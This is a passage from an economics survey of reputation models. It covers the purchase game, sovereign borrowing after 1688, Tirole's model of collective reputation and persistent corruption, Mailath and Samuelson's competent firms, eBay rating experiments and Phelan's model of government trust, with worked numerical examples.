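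The most important exception for ordinary trade arises when buyers can refuse to buy. In the product-choice game, even a buyer who orders the standard product leaves a record of the seller's effort. In what Mailath and Samuelson call the purchase game, the buyer either buys or stays away. If he buys, high effort gives both players 1, while low effort gives the seller 2 and the buyer −1. If he stays away, both get 0. He does not buy if he thinks the chance of high effort is below one half. The seller then cannot prove him wrong, so the next buyer knows no more than he did. Even if buyers think she may be committed to high effort, there is an equilibrium in which nobody ever buys and she gets 0, however patient she is.

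The single sale in the first section has the same structure when it is repeated with new buyers. In the chain-store game, by contrast, a rival who doubts that the chain will fight opens a shop, and everyone sees how the chain responds. A central bank can also deliver low inflation when nobody expects it. A seller whom nobody trusts has to show her quality in some other way, such as by giving out free samples, which Klein and Leffler mention, or by making her first sale at a loss, as the newcomer does in Shapiro's model.

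## Tirole on corruption and the reputation of a group, 1996

Rulers who wanted to borrow faced the same doubts as a seller without a record, especially in wartime. North and Weingast (1989) argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* that a ruler can make his promises credible either by building a record of keeping them or by accepting rules that prevent him from breaking them. A good record had very rarely been enough. A king who may lose his throne in a war puts less weight on future loans (his discount factor falls) just when he most wants to keep his lenders' money.

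The Stuart kings of England had a poor record of repaying their debts, even in peacetime. In 1617 James I borrowed about £96,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. He paid the first year's interest but refused to return the principal, and made the lenders renew the loan each year. The Crown repaid them in 1628. In 1672 it stopped payment on more than £1 million of debt.

In 1688 Parliament replaced James II with William III and Mary II. From then on, the Crown could change the terms of a loan only with the consent of Parliament, which represented the people who owned wealth. The king could no longer dismiss judges at will, and Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each long-term loan. North and Weingast saw these limits as a complement to reputation, because the limits held in the emergencies in which reputation fails.

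### What lenders thought of the settlement of 1688

North and Weingast's evidence comes from the market for government debt. The Crown owed about £1 million in 1688 and nearly £17 million, or roughly 40 percent of national income, in 1697. It paid 14 percent on its long-term loan of 1693, between 6 and 8 percent by the end of the decade, and 3 percent in 1731. Lenders had probably come to trust the Crown more, since it was borrowing much more at lower rates.

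The timing of the fall in interest rates is the weak point. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt: Britain 1690-1790*, found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars, and moved with Dutch rates. Britain also did not borrow more cheaply than countries that protected property less well.

Sussman (2022), in *Financial Developments in London in the Seventeenth Century*, used the account books of the Corporation of London, the city's government, to find the interest rates that a borrower other than the Crown paid. Rates in London fell by 3.5 percentage points during the century, in parallel with Amsterdam's, and had reached Amsterdam's level by 1680, when they briefly fell to 4 percent. After 1688 the two cities' rates diverged again until the 1730s. If the settlement had made property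 in general much safer, one would expect them to have converged.

Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, replied that interest rates are a poor test. A high rate gives an untrustworthy king more reason to default, so lenders protect themselves mainly by lending him less and for shorter periods. The amount of long-term debt is therefore more informative. It was zero until 1693, then rose to £1.2 million in 1695 and £29.6 million in 1715. Long-term rates, which Cox separates from short-term ones, fell from 13.5 percent in 1694 to 8.5 percent in 1699.

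Cox also credits different reforms. Parliament began to grant taxes for short periods, so the king had to keep asking for renewals. Under James II, the taxes that Parliament could let lapse were worth about 7 percent of the Crown's annual income, after discounting for the time until they expired. Under William and Mary the figure was 69 percent. Parliament also took control of new borrowing. The loans it authorised rose from about 5 percent of the Crown's annual income to 75 percent in the first years after 1688, and were still 46 percent in 1699 and 1700, after the war with France had ended.

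The volume of lending supports the narrower claim that the Crown's promises to its lenders became more credible after 1693. Interest rates give little support to the broader claim that all private property became more secure.

Some of the people responsible for repaying a long-term loan had no part in promising to repay it. Parliament's membership changes, and lenders judge new members partly by what earlier members did. Tirole studied how new members inherit a reputation in this way in groups such as a civil service or a firm's workforce.

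### Honest, dishonest and opportunistic officials

In Tirole's model, an official meets a new citizen in each period. The citizen gives the official either a valuable task that requires trust or a lesser one in which cheating would do her less harm. A share α of officials are honest and never cheat, a share β are dishonest and always cheat, and the remaining share γ are opportunists. Each official stays for another period with probability λ, and a newcomer replaces anyone who leaves.

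If an official has ever cheated, the citizen finds out with probability x. Otherwise she knows nothing about him, not even how long he has served. (In the more general version, x rises with the number of offences, but each one adds less than the one before.)

This last assumption prevents an official from building a personal reputation through good behaviour. The hard-working seller in Fudenberg and Levine's theorem at least doubles her reputation whenever a doubting buyer sees her effort. In Tirole's model, an official who has been honest for twenty years looks the same as a newcomer or a cheat whom nobody has caught, so the citizen has to judge all of them by what she knows about officials in general.

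Suppose that 30 percent of officials are honest, 10 percent are dishonest and 60 percent are opportunists, and that λ is 0.9 and x is 0.5. Compared with offering the lesser task, the citizen gains 1 from offering the valuable one if the official behaves honestly and loses 4 if he cheats. She therefore offers the valuable task only if she is at least 80 percent sure that he won't cheat.

### Two levels of corruption under the same conditions

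If all opportunists are honest, only the dishonest have anything to hide. On average, a share Y of the people who always cheat appear clean, either because they are new or because the citizen has not found out. With a constant x, Y = 1 − λx, which is 0.55 here. A citizen who knows nothing against an official therefore expects honesty with probability

(α + γ)/(α + γ + βY) = 0.9/0.955, or 94 percent.

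That is above 80 percent, so she trusts him. An opportunist then has a reason to keep his record clean. Let G be his gain from cheating once, and let the valuable task be worth 1 more to him than the lesser one. His discount factor δ includes the chance that he leaves. If he starts cheating, he gains G in every period, and from the next period on he loses the valuable task with probability x. He stays honest if

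G < δx.

With G = 0.3 and δ = 0.855, this is 0.3 < 0.43, so low corruption is an equilibrium.

Now suppose that all opportunists cheat. A citizen who knows nothing against an official expects honesty with probability

α/(α + (β + γ)Y) = 0.3/0.685, or 44 percent.

When the principal offers everybody the lesser task, a clean record brings an official nothing, so opportunists might as well cheat. High corruption is therefore an equilibrium too. In *Persistence of Corruption*, an earlier version of the theory, Tirole described honesty in such a society as a low-yield investment.

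Both outcomes are possible only if citizens are neither too ignorant nor too well informed. In the example, low corruption is impossible if x is below 0.35, because cheating is discovered too rarely to deter anyone. High corruption is impossible if x is above 0.99, because an official who appears clean then almost certainly is. Between these values, the same officials with the same temptations can be mostly honest or mostly corrupt.

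### Why one bad period can last for ever

Tirole's main result concerns how a group moves from one outcome to the other. Suppose corruption is low, but in period 0 the gain from cheating is unusually large. In the example, a gain of 1.2, four times the usual 0.3, is enough to tempt every opportunist. In period 1 the gain returns to 0.3.

The opportunists who cheated in period 0 go on cheating for as long as they serve. A citizen may discover that they have cheated at least once, but further cheating does not make this discovery more likely, so they gain nothing by stopping.

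Opportunists who arrive in period 1 have done nothing wrong, but citizens cannot tell them from their elders. Even if every newcomer stayed honest, citizens would become confident only as the old opportunists left. In period t, the share λᵗ of the old ones remain, and confidence in an official who appears clean is

(α + γ(1 − λᵗ))/(α + γ(1 − λᵗ) + βY + γ(1 − x)λᵗ).

With the numbers above, this gives:

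| Period | Opportunists who have never cheated, as a share of all officials | Confidence in an official who appears clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 53% |
| 3 | 16% | 63% |
| 5 | 25% | 70% |
| 9 | 37% | 79.6% |
| 10 | 39% | 81.2% |

The best a newcomer in period 1 can hope for is that citizens will withhold the valuable task for nine periods and offer it again in the tenth. If he cheats in each of the nine periods, he gains 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.855 + …, or 1.56 valued at the start. A clean record would help him only from the tenth period on, by removing a 50 percent risk of losing a task worth 1. That benefit is worth 0.5 × 0.855⁹/(1 − 0.855), or 0.84, at the start. He therefore cheats at once, even if he believes all the other newcomers will be honest.

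Because he and the others of his generation cheat, the group does not improve. In period 2, every opportunist who arrived earlier has cheated, so the next newcomers also face at least nine periods of suspicion and make the same calculation, as does every later generation. Corruption continues long after the last official who served in period 0 has left.

People often explain corruption by national character, an explanation Tirole considered futile. In his model, officials are the same before and after period 0, and only their history differs. His result also differs from the trigger strategies of earlier sections, in which people could agree at any time to trust again, though coordinating might be hard. In Tirole's model, trusting an official in period 1 would be a mistake even if everyone agreed to do it, because too many of the officials who appear clean are certain to cheat.

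Levin (2009), in *The Dynamics of Collective Reputation*, extended the model to conditions that change at random. He found that a group with a good reputation can keep it when conditions worsen, while better conditions may not help a group with a bad one. In the example, low corruption survives until the gain from cheating rises from 0.3 to above 0.43. But once corruption is high, a lasting fall in the gain to 0.2 does not reduce it, because cheating is still better than waiting nine periods to be trusted. The gain would have to fall to about 0.12 before newcomers had any reason to wait.

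### Crackdowns and amnesties

Suppose a government tries to reverse the damage with a short campaign, enforcing the law so strictly in period 1 that no opportunist cheats. At the start of period 2, the newcomers of period 1 still have clean records, but at least eight more periods of suspicion lie ahead. Cheating through those eight periods is worth 1.48, whereas a clean record is worth at most 0.98. So the newcomers start cheating as soon as the campaign ends, and the campaign has no lasting effect.

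The same formulas imply that a campaign would have to last at least six periods. After five periods, four periods of suspicion would remain, and a clean record would be worth 1.84 to an opportunist, compared with 2.07 for cheating throughout his career. After six periods, the clean record would be worth 2.16, so he could do better by staying honest. An official in this example serves ten periods on average, so the government would have to keep up the pressure for more than half a normal career. Even then, trust would return only if people expected it to, since high corruption would still be an equilibrium.

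Tirole admitted in 1993 that he had only an example of corruption rising more easily than it falls, not a general theorem. In his 1996 article he goes further and, according to the abstract, derives necessary and sufficient conditions under which a group can rebuild its reputation.

An amnesty is another possible way out. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Questions on Required Reading #6* (2008), a set of exercises on the 1996 article, includes a question about its effects. In the example, if an amnesty erased every record and opportunists then stayed honest, citizens would be 90 percent sure that each official would act honestly, and trust could return immediately. Opportunists would have a reason to stay honest because they would again have a clean record to lose.

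But the amnesty must hide past offences from citizens as well as cancel the punishment. If citizens still hear of old offences and cannot tell them from new ones, an official who has cheated loses nothing by cheating again. Officials who expect another amnesty also have less to fear from a bad record now.

### Officials who want to look tough

An official can also be corrupt by refusing to do his job without a bribe. In Tirole's model of extortion, a firm needs a service, such as a permit, and decides whether to offer a bribe. Honest officials always provide the service, and corrupt ones provide it only for a bribe. Opportunistic officials dislike refusing service, because it troubles their conscience or might get them punished, but a reputation for toughness brings them bribes later. The firm sometimes learns that an official has previously provided the service without a bribe.

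Again there can be two equilibria. If opportunists always give in, a firm that knows nothing about an official faces a small risk of refusal and offers no bribe. If opportunists refuse, the risk is large and the firm pays. With the same shares, survival rate and chance of discovery as before, the risk is 17 percent if opportunists give in and 81 percent if they refuse. Both outcomes are possible for any bribe between 17 and 81 percent of what the service is worth to the firm, as long as the official does not lose too much by refusing once. For a bribe of 1, the limit on that loss is about 2.9, the present value of the bribes he would forgo by giving in.

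Better information about past conduct encourages honesty when citizens are deciding whom to trust, because cheats have more to lose. But in the extortion model, it gives officials more reason to refuse firms that do not pay, since other firms are more likely to hear if an official gives in. If firms knew every official's past perfectly and officials served long enough, anyone not known to have given in would almost certainly be tough, and firms would pay him. Tirole therefore suggested that anti-corruption policy should depend on the form of corruption, but did not work out how.

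### A firm as a group of workers

The buyer of a car doesn't know which worker built it, so workers have no reputation of their own with buyers. Buyers judge the firm by the average quality of its past products. The firm judges each worker by what it knows about him, and Tirole argues that a worker takes care because the firm may catch him being careless and dismiss him.

Suppose each worker makes one product per period and receives its price. A good product is worth 1 to buyers, a bad one is worth nothing, and the firm catches half of the workers who have made bad ones. The shares of honest, dishonest and opportunistic workers among new recruits are the same as before. If opportunists work hard, the product sells for 0.98, because the firm soon catches most of the dishonest workers. If opportunists don't work hard, it sells for 0.70.

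A worker who makes an effort costing him G in each period earns (p − G)/(1 − 0.855) over his career, where p is the price. One who never makes an effort earns p/(1 − 0.4275), because he also has to survive an even chance of dismissal each period. A worker therefore does better by making the effort if G is less than about 0.75p. This limit is 0.73 in the firm with a good reputation and 0.52 in the firm with a bad one. If effort costs 0.6, the same kind of opportunist works hard in the good firm but shirks in the bad one, because the lower price there makes the job not worth the effort of keeping it.

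After a period of lax management, such a firm may be unable to recover by dismissing only the workers it catches. Tirole thought its only chance might then be to dismiss everybody, including the honest workers, if it could afford to. A country cannot dismiss its citizens, but a government might dismiss an entire police force or customs office.

### Whether history explains corruption that lasts

Corruption tends to last. Robert Putnam reported in 1993 that Italy's regions ranked almost the same in civic engagement as they had a century earlier, and international indices of corruption barely changed in their first two or three decades. But any slow-changing cause of corruption would produce the same pattern, so this evidence cannot show that inherited suspicion is responsible.

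Tirole mentions other causes. A poor government collects little tax and pays its officials badly, so they take bribes, which reduces tax revenue further. Corrupt officials also prefer corrupt subordinates, who share bribes with them and are afraid to denounce them. In India around 1991, a superintending engineer's post in the coastal deltas could cost up to 40 times its annual salary, and the buyer could expect to hold it for two years. Anyone who paid that much would have to collect about twenty years' salary in bribes each year to recover it, whether or not the public trusted him.

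These explanations call for different remedies. If corrupt superiors are the problem, Tirole expects an anti-corruption campaign to work best when it removes people at the top. China's campaign of the 2010s did this. It broke an unwritten rule protecting members of the country's highest ruling committee, and a retired member received a life sentence in 2015. If suspicion is the problem, punishing a few senior people achieves little unless newcomers also have time to build a good reputation for the group.

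The explanations also make different predictions about newcomers whom outsiders can recognise. Tirole's mechanism requires that citizens cannot tell new officials from old ones. With the shares assumed above, a citizen who knew that an official was new, and who expected opportunistic newcomers to be honest, would be 90 percent sure that he would act honestly and could trust him at once. A new agency with new staff should therefore be able to escape the old one's reputation. If its officials are soon just as corrupt even though the public gave them a fresh start, the cause is more likely to be low pay or corrupt superiors.

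Any theory of persistent corruption has to allow for recoveries like England's. Tirole notes that corruption was pervasive there two centuries before he wrote and had since greatly subsided. His model permits this if officials behave honestly for long enough that the suspicion fades, but it does not explain what kept English officials honest in the meantime.

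## Firms that must show they are not incompetent, 2001 to 2010

In most of the models so far, an opportunist behaves well so that people will take her for someone who always does. Mailath and Samuelson's *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* reversed this. Competent firms in their model can choose high or low effort, inept firms can only exert low effort, and no firm is committed to high effort. A competent firm works hard so that buyers will not take it for an inept one.

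Vickers's dry policymaker also acted to set herself apart, and she needed only one period because people saw exactly what she did. In Mailath and Samuelson's model, buyers see only whether a product turned out well, which depends partly on luck. A competent firm therefore has to keep proving itself, and doing so may eventually no longer be profitable.

### What a good outcome is worth

Mailath and Samuelson give a simplified version of the model in their survey. Suppose that high effort leads to a good outcome 80 percent of the time and low effort 20 percent of the time. A good outcome is worth 1 to the buyer and a bad one nothing. Buyers pay in advance, and the price equals the quality they expect. If they expect competent firms to work hard, and think that this firm is competent with probability μ, the price is

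0.8μ + 0.2(1 − μ) = 0.2 + 0.6μ.

Because buyers have already paid, effort can benefit the firm only by improving its reputation. By Bayes' rule, one outcome has these effects:

| Reputation today | After a good outcome | After a bad outcome | Difference in next period's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.96 | 0.02 |

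Effort raises the chance of a good outcome by 60 percentage points. At a reputation of 0.5, next period's price is 0.36 higher after a good outcome than after a bad one, so effort raises that price by 0.6 × 0.36, or about 0.22, on average. At a reputation of 0.99, effort raises it by only 0.013, because buyers who are almost sure that the firm is competent blame a bad outcome on bad luck.

### Why steady effort collapses

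Suppose that effort costs the firm 0.1 and is worth 0.6 to buyers, and that the firm's discount factor is 0.9. Even though effort is worth more than it costs, buyers cannot rely on a competent firm to work hard in every period. If its reputation starts at 0.5, four good outcomes in a row raise it to 0.996. One more period of effort then adds less than 0.05 to the present value of all the firm's later prices, so the firm would rather save the 0.1.

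The firm also cannot work hard only until its reputation is good enough. Each good outcome raises its reputation, from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.94, 0.985 and then 0.996. Suppose buyers expect it to stop working hard at 0.996. From then on, competent and inept firms behave alike, so the price falls to 0.2. Buyers can no longer learn anything about the firm from outcomes, so the price stays there forever. At 0.985, a good outcome would then bring the firm the lowest possible price, so it stops working hard there too. The same argument applies at 0.94 and every lower reputation.

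Effort unravels downward from the best reputation, much as deterrence in Selten's puzzle unravels backward from the last town. The firm never works hard in the only Markov perfect equilibrium without randomising. Mailath and Samuelson showed in 2001 that the difficulty extends beyond this simple case.

### Owners who may have changed

Effort becomes worthwhile again if buyers can never be sure who owns the firm. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each period that a new owner takes over without buyers noticing, and half of new owners are competent. The firm's reputation then cannot rise above 0.93, however good its record. A bad outcome at that level lowers its reputation to 0.75 and reduces next period's price by 0.11.

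The firm is certain to keep working if the cost of effort is no more than the discount factor, times the chance that the owner stays, times 0.6, times the smallest price difference that an outcome can make. The price difference is smallest at the highest and lowest reputations that a firm can reach. With a discount factor of 0.9, this gives:

| Chance of a new owner each period | Highest possible reputation | Price difference there | Cost of effort at which the firm still works |
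|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.993 | 0.015 | 0.008 |
| 10% | 0.93 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The last column counts only the effect on the next price, so the true limits are higher. Very frequent changes of owner weaken the incentive again, because the current owner is less likely to collect the higher price. Mailath and Samuelson call it seemingly paradoxical that a firm can benefit when its customers constantly fear that it might go bad.

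Bengt Holmström had described a related effect in 1982. In his model, managers work hard to make employers think them talented, and ease off as employers learn how talented they are. A manager's wage rises with his apparent talent even if nobody expects him to make an effort, whereas buyers in Mailath and Samuelson's model pay more for competence only if they expect competent firms to work hard. If they expect low effort from every firm, they pay 0.2 whatever a firm's record, and no firm has a reason to work. Changes of owner make steady effort possible but do not rule out this bad equilibrium.

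The collapse also depends on the restriction to Markov perfect equilibria. Without it, buyers could discipline even a firm that they knew to be competent. If effort costs 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.9, they could do this by expecting low effort, and paying only 0.2, for one period after each bad outcome. Mailath and Samuelson exclude such punishments because they have in mind many customers who each know only their own experience. A customer with a faulty product cannot tell whether others were equally unlucky, so customers cannot coordinate a punishment. This describes a restaurant's customers reasonably well, but it describes people who read one another's ratings online less well.

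### Found out in the end

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, returned to sellers who imitate a committed type and asked how long the imitation can last. They assumed that the seller's type never changes, that buyers see only noisy signals of her effort, and that every signal is possible whatever she does. If she is an opportunist, buyers eventually become practically certain of it. This holds in every Nash equilibrium, so it does not depend on the Markov restriction. A reputation can last only if it is for behaviour that would be an equilibrium if the game were played once.

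To see why, suppose that buyers never found her out. Their estimate of the chance that she is committed would settle at some level above zero. New reports would then no longer change it, so buyers must expect an opportunist to work as hard as a committed seller. They would therefore place the same trusting order whether reports were good or bad. Sooner or later the seller would realise that bad reports did her no harm, and she would stop working. Her reports would then become worse than a committed seller's, and buyers would learn from the difference, so their estimate cannot settle above zero.

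Buyers can be very slow to learn that a seller is not committed. In the earlier example, a good report follows high effort two thirds of the time and low effort one third of the time. If an opportunist slacks in one period out of 20, she gets good reports 65 percent of the time instead of 66.7 percent. Buyers who are 90 percent sure that she is committed would need about 7,100 sales to become 90 percent sure that she is not. If she slacks in one period out of five, they would need about 450.

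The theorem is therefore compatible with Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee, which covers a seller's average payoff from the start of the game. With a discount factor of 0.99, payoffs after the first 450 sales make up only about 1 percent of that average. The guarantee also shrinks as her reputation falls, and with reports this noisy it is only about 1.3 per period at a reputation of 10 percent.

Cripps and colleagues think the long run matters, even though the seller gives it little weight, because outsiders studying a business relationship often do not know how old it is, and because low effort hurts later customers as much as it would have hurt earlier ones. They conclude that a model of lasting reputation needs something that keeps renewing doubt about the seller's type, such as unseen changes of owner or, in Phelan's model, of government.

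Mehmet Ekmekci, Olivier Gossner and Andrea Wilson later found conditions under which such changes make the guarantee permanent. Suppose that each period there is a 1 percent chance that a new seller takes over, and that 1 percent of new sellers are committed. Buyers must then believe there is at least a 1 in 10,000 chance that the current seller is committed, however bad the record. A patient enough seller can rebuild her reputation from there at any time.

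### Customers who leave after one bad outcome

Hörner (2002), in *Reputation and Competition*, showed that competition can keep firms working hard even if their owners never change. Klein and Leffler had assumed that customers desert a firm that cheats them. Hörner wanted to explain why a disappointment that was probably bad luck would make a customer leave a firm she had trusted for years.

His answer is that she can switch to a firm with a better reputation. Suppose that half of a large number of firms are competent, and that the chances of a good outcome are 80 and 20 percent as before. After three periods, 26 percent of firms have a perfect record, and 98.5 percent of those are competent. If one of them now has its first bad outcome, its reputation falls to 0.94. A monopolist in that position would have to lower its price by less than 0.03. But rivals whose record is still perfect have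 a reputation of 0.996, and in the equilibrium Hörner studies they charge the same price as the firm that had the bad outcome, so it loses all its customers at once.

Hörner proved that customers cannot be more forgiving in an equilibrium in which competent firms always work hard and all surviving firms charge the same price at any given time. Customers can switch firms in every period, so those who trust their firm least leave. Their departure raises the average quality of the firms that still have customers, which gives the next most doubtful customers a reason to leave too. This continues until only firms with perfect records are left.

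Each firm then has a lot to lose if its price is high enough above its costs. With an effort cost of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, a lasting profit of about 0.05 per period is enough to keep a firm making the effort. Prices start low and rise as the surviving firms' reputations improve. As in Klein and Leffler's theory, a firm that undercut its rivals would only make customers suspicious.

The drawback is that customers also punish bad luck. A competent firm that always works hard has a one in five chance of failing in each period, so almost half of such firms are gone after three periods. Hörner notes other equilibria in which customers forgive a bad outcome if the firm then lowers its price enough.

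### When proving oneself does harm

The threat of losing customers can also make an honest expert behave badly. Mailath and Samuelson present a model of this that Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki published in 2003. Suppose half of a doctor's patients need an operation and half need pills, and only the doctor can tell which. The right treatment is worth 1 to both doctor and patient, and the wrong one is worth -2 to each. Ten percent of doctors are bad and always operate. Later patients hear which treatments a doctor gave, but not whether they were necessary.

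An honest doctor operates on half of her patients, so each operation a doctor performs doubles the odds that she is bad. After four operations in a row, patients put the probability that she is bad at 64 percent, and after five at 78 percent. Even if they expect honest doctors to give the right treatment, patients stay away once that probability exceeds two thirds.

Suppose an honest doctor has performed four operations in a row and the fifth patient needs one too. If she operates, nobody will ever come to her again. If she prescribes pills, she loses 3 compared with operating, but she proves that she is not the type who always operates. With a discount factor above 0.75, she prescribes pills. Patients foresee that the fifth patient would get pills whatever was wrong, so they stay away after the fourth operation. The same argument applies to the fourth patient, the third and so on. If the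 doctor values the future enough, nobody ever comes to her, even though an honest doctor wants exactly what her patients want.

Mailath and Samuelson's competent firm and the honest doctor both want buyers to tell them apart from a worse type. The firm does this by working hard, which buyers want anyway, but the doctor can do it only by withholding operations from people who need them.

### Who buys a good name

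Owners sometimes sell a firm's name along with the business. In Mailath and Samuelson's model, when an owner leaves, competent and inept newcomers compete to buy the firm's reputation. Competent newcomers are most likely to buy an average reputation, which they hope to build into a good one. Inept newcomers find it more profitable to buy either a high reputation, which they then deplete, or a low one.

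The reason may lie in the price differences above. At a reputation of 0.5, an owner who works hard can expect next period's price to be 0.22 higher than an inept owner can. At 0.99 or 0.01, she can expect only 0.013 more, which does not cover the cost of her effort. An inept owner of a name with a reputation of 0.99 can benefit from it for some time. If buyers expect competent owners to work hard and the firm does not change hands again, its reputation takes almost seven periods on average to fall below 0.5.

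In an earlier version of the article, from 1998, Mailath and Samuelson explain that average reputations are the most valuable to competent firms only in the sense that they are the ones these firms are most likely to buy. An average name does not necessarily sell for more than a good one.

Tadelis (2001), in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, agrees that good names are a poor guide to who owns them, but finds that trading them has a benefit. An owner who is about to retire would normally stop working, as Barro's opportunist does in the last period, but if she can sell her firm's name, she still cares about its reputation. At a reputation of 0.5, a last period of effort that costs her 0.1 raises the price the next owner can charge by 0.22 on average, and he will pay her something for that increase.

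### Postcards with and without a reputation

On the auction site eBay, sellers usually receive payment before they ship the goods, and anyone can start again under a new name. Buyers and sellers rate each other as positive, neutral or negative after each sale. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) ran the first randomised field experiment on an online rating system.

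One of the researchers, John Swanson, was an established dealer in old postcards. More than 2,000 people had rated him positively and only one negatively. He put together 200 pairs of similar lots and randomly assigned one lot in each pair to be sold under his own name and the other under one of seven new names. The lots in a pair went on sale in different weeks, with similar descriptions and the same starting price and service.

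In the 198 usable pairs, 63 percent of the lots listed under the established name sold, compared with 56 percent of those under the new names. Taking both prices and unsold lots into account, the researchers estimated that buyers would pay the established seller 8.1 percent more. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from just below zero to almost 20 percent.

An advantage of 8 percent would be about a dollar on a lot with the average starting price of $13, much less than a seller would gain by taking the buyer's money and sending nothing. But a dealer who had to start again under a new name after such a fraud would lose as much as he had gained after 12 or 13 further sales, and Swanson usually offered dozens of items a week. The same 8 percent would be a weak deterrent for a seller with few sales ahead of him.

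The experiment avoids a problem with the 15 or so earlier studies, which compared different sellers. Experienced sellers may also write better descriptions and answer questions faster, so what buyers paid for better service could be mistaken for an effect of ratings. The results of these studies varied widely. In one study of golf clubs, sellers with more than 675 positive comments earned about $46 more than new ones, over 10 percent of the average price. Three other studies found that positive ratings had no effect.

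### Complaints, exits and new names

In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues bought lots from three of the new sellers and left one or two negative ratings for each, complaining that the goods were not as described. They then compared 35 more pairs of lots. To their surprise, the complaints did not affect what buyers were willing to pay.

Buyers had good reason to care about earlier complaints when a seller had few ratings. Among eBay sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, 2.5 percent of sales led to a neutral or negative rating if the seller already had one, compared with 0.7 percent if he had none. Among sellers with at least 500 positive ratings, one earlier neutral or negative rating made no detectable difference to this rate. This matches Mailath and Samuelson's model, where a bad outcome changes buyers' beliefs much less when they are already nearly certain about the firm.

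Buyers may reach that point quickly. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, combined a model of how people rate sellers with eBay data and a survey. They found that buyers could identify a seller's type more than 95 percent of the time after 25 transactions, even though ratings are biased. If types never changed, later ratings would give sellers little reason to keep working hard.

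Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers over time and found a much stronger reaction to negative ratings than Resnick and his colleagues had. A seller's sales grew by 5 percent a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8 percent a week after it. Four weeks at the second rate instead of the first would leave sales about 41 percent lower. Later negative ratings had much less effect.

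Part of the explanation may be what buyers could see. During the postcard experiment, eBay's auction pages showed only the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones, and buyers had to click to find a complaint. eBay added the percentage of positive ratings in 2003, and an early version of Cabral and Hortacsu's study found that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after that change. The studies also differed in what they measured and in method. Resnick and his colleagues measured willingness to pay and assigned complaints at random. Without random assignment, a seller whose service was getting worse might lose sales and receive a complaint for the same reason.

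After the first negative rating, further ones arrived 25 percent faster. Sellers may make less effort once their record is no longer perfect. Whatever caused the first complaint may also have continued, or buyers may complain more readily about a seller who already has one. In Mailath and Samuelson's model, a competent firm gains more from effort after it slips from a very high reputation, so a drop in effort would count against that part of the theory.

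Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and just before leaving, sellers received more complaints than their lifetime average. They may be running down a reputation they no longer need, but complaints may also drive sellers away. Cabral and Hortacsu pointed out in 2004 that some departing sellers may return under a new name. They also suggested that better sellers have more reason to build up a record by buying things first, because eBay combines the ratings people earn as buyers and as sellers.

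## Phelan's government that changes unseen, 2006 to 2026

Customers may not notice when a firm changes hands, while citizens usually know who governs them but not whether the people now in charge would keep a promise they could gain by breaking. Phelan built a model of this uncertainty to explain three patterns. Governments betray trust erratically, with long periods of stable taxes or exchange rates in between. After a betrayal, people return only gradually to investing in the country or holding its money and debt. A government that has recently broken a promise is more likely to break another than one with a long record of keeping them.

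A model with permanent types does not produce these patterns. If types never changed in Phelan's game, a patient enough opportunist would imitate the trustworthy type forever, and nobody would see a betrayal. After a betrayal, households would know they faced an opportunist and would never produce again. Barro's opportunist does cheat at random, but only near the end of a known term, and people do not trust her again while she is in office. Phelan explained the timing of betrayals by letting one type of government replace another, which Cole, Dow and English had already done to explain why countries settle old debts.

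### What households can infer

In each period, a large number of households decide whether to produce a good that costs c to make and is worth y. The government then either taxes output at a fixed rate t or confiscates all of it. A low-tax government, the commitment type, always taxes at rate t. An opportunistic one does whatever brings it more revenue over time. If households put the chance of confiscation at s, producing brings each of them (1 − s)(1 − t)y − c on average. They are therefore willing to produce only if s is at most

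s* = 1 − c/((1 − t)y).

Suppose y = 1, t = 0.5 and c = 0.25. A household that produces gains 0.25 if the government taxes and loses 0.25 if it confiscates, so s* is one half.

At the start of each period there is a 10 percent chance that the government changes type, from low-tax to opportunistic or the reverse, and households do not see the change. A government that confiscates proves that it is opportunistic, but by the next period a low-tax government may have replaced it. The government's reputation, the probability that it is the low-tax type, therefore never falls below 0.10. It cannot rise above 0.90 either, because even a government that has just proved trustworthy may have been replaced by an opportunistic one.

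### Why opportunists randomise

If opportunists always confiscated, then just after a confiscation households would expect another with probability 0.9, and nobody would produce. An opportunist would then lose nothing by setting the low tax, since there would be nothing to confiscate. Households would conclude that it was the low-tax type, its reputation would jump to 0.90, and everyone would produce in the next period. The opportunist would therefore do better by setting the low tax for one period, so constant confiscation cannot be a Markov perfect equilibrium.

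This argument depends on Phelan's assumption, stated in a footnote, that households see the tax rate even when nobody produces. A distrusted government can then prove itself without giving up any revenue, while a distrusted seller in the purchase game has no chance to prove itself.

If opportunists never confiscated, households would expect good conduct from both types and would produce in every period, even straight after a betrayal. An opportunist could then gain 0.5 by confiscating, without lowering its later payoffs, so constant good conduct cannot be a Markov perfect equilibrium either.

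The second argument does not apply when a government's type is permanent, because a single confiscation then removes all doubt about the type and households stop producing for good. That threat deters an opportunistic government from confiscating. With even a tiny chance of replacement, households are never certain of the government's type, so they cannot carry out the threat. Phelan's result therefore holds however rarely governments change.

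### From betrayal back to full trust

With a discount factor of 0.9, the equilibrium is as follows:

| Periods of good conduct since the last betrayal | Reputation | Households that produce | Chance that an opportunist confiscates | Households' estimate of the chance of confiscation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 50% | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 81% | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 100% | 1 | 0.48 |
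| 3 or more | 0.90 | 100% | 1 | 0.10 |

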